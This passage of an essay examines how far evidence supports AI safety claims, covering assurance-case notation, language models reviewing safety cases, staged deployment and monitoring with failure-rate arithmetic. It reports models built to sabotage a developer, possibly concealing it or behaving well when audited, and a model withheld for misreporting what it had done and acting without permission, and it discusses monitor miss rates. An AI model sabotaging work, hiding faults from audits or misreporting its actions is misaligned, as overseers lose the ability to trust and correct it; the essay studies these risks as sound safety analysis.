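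The most common notation for assurance cases, the Goal Structuring Notation, arranges the argument as a tree. The top goal is the main claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims together support it, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. For CoinRun, the top goal might be that the agent collects the coin in at least 97% of the levels players will use. It would depend on two smaller claims, that the agent achieves this rate on levels from the original generator and that players will use only levels from that generator. The reviewer's 1,000 levels are evidence for only the first claim. The second would need something like a record of how the game supplies levels.

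The notation also includes objections, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as a recording of the agent stuck at the wall on a player's level. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that players can design their own levels, weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

Assurance cases can be very long. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such cases may focus on presentation and neglect the argument, so it is tempting to give the review to a language model too.

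Yu and colleagues tested how well four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and wrote the models' instructions from these. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models did relatively well. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help the people writing the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can assist human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

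Newer models may well do better, but the study's numerical scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not how often they missed flaws. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to plant known flaws in sound assurance cases and count how many the model missed, as they already do with programs and trained models. Until they do, a language model's approval of a safety case is another pass whose strength as evidence is unknown.

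### What developers claim

Anthropic's trial with three sabotaging models produced a good example of a limited claim. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the company's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They do not extend this conclusion to models that conceal sabotage, make it look like honest mistakes or behave well when they recognise an audit.

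The range of cases also matters. The saboteurs did most of their damage on work related to Anthropic and, on most tests with other work, looked much like the benign models. An audit without realistic Anthropic tasks would have had much less evidence of sabotage to find. The miss rate is the only part of the claim that remains poorly estimated. With only three saboteurs, it could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

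Readers of Anthropic's published audit results for Claude Mythos 5.2 need to know whether the model's behaviour under audit represents its behaviour in use. But, as cheema objected, the results give almost no estimate of how awareness of a test changed the model's choices.

Some reviews support only a comparison. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Such a comparison can be fairly reliable even if the tests miss many faults, as long as they miss about the same share in both models. This one was enough to justify holding the model back. If the new model had matched its predecessor, the two could still have shared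 faults that the tests could not detect.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover deployment. The measures it lists include manual review of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and thresholds that block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested.

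These are mostly good practices, but a list of practices does not by itself imply any limit on failures. Littlewood and Strigini made this complaint about conventional software in 2011, when they found it astonishing that users of a leading safety standard still could not agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability. They had also summed up aviation's software standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that could not establish it, though some people called this paraphrase a caricature. So a developer who matched aviation's rigour would still have to show how its practices affect the failure rate.

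### Can such a guarded claim guide a decision?

A manager deciding whether to release a system may find all this unhelpful. The manager wants to know whether the system is safe, and the reviewer replies with a failure rate for one range of cases, a list of assumptions and several ways the claim could lapse. If every certificate has so many qualifications, the manager may stop reading them and treat each certificate as a plain pass.

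A weaker claim can show what else needs to change. When British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its software-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The assessors then re-examined the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

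AI developers can similarly limit what a system can do until they have better evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Models first train in sandboxes, isolated environments with no live internet access, then OpenAI's employees use them, and finally the public does. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring at first, when it is least sure how the model will behave.

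The zero-failure formula shows how quickly such stages can safely grow. Suppose a system has handled *n* real cases, and a monitor that detects 60% of failures has reported none. The failure rate among cases of that kind is then below 5/*n*. The developer should expect at most five failures in the next stage if it is as large as everything so far, and at most 50 if it is ten times as large, whether *n* is 1,000 or a million. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes that the tester sees every failure, gives a one in two chance of getting through a stage of the same size without any failure, and a one in eleven chance for a stage ten times as large.

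This calculation assumes that the next stage brings the same kinds of cases. Moving from employees to the public brings different kinds, so the developer has to multiply by *B* again or start with a small group of the new users.

Monitoring can also stop failures from continuing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI uses when it trains and evaluates its stronger models with tools. Classifiers examine the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

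An hour is soon enough to stop a chatbot that has begun to give bad advice, but it may be too late to stop an agent that is copying confidential files. The monitor is also an automated reviewer with its own miss rate, and it may miss the same faults as the pre-release review. OpenAI seems to recognise how much depends on reliable monitoring. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the company's proposal that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

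Staging and monitoring help only with failures that people can notice and survive. If a single failure would be intolerable, a limit of 5/*n* is not reassuring, because the developer would have to risk that failure to lower the limit. Littlewood and Strigini saw only a few options for such systems. Society could openly accept a weaker requirement, at least early in a system's life, deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets the strict requirement, or not deploy it. They regarded accepting the weaker requirement as a social and political decision about risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.
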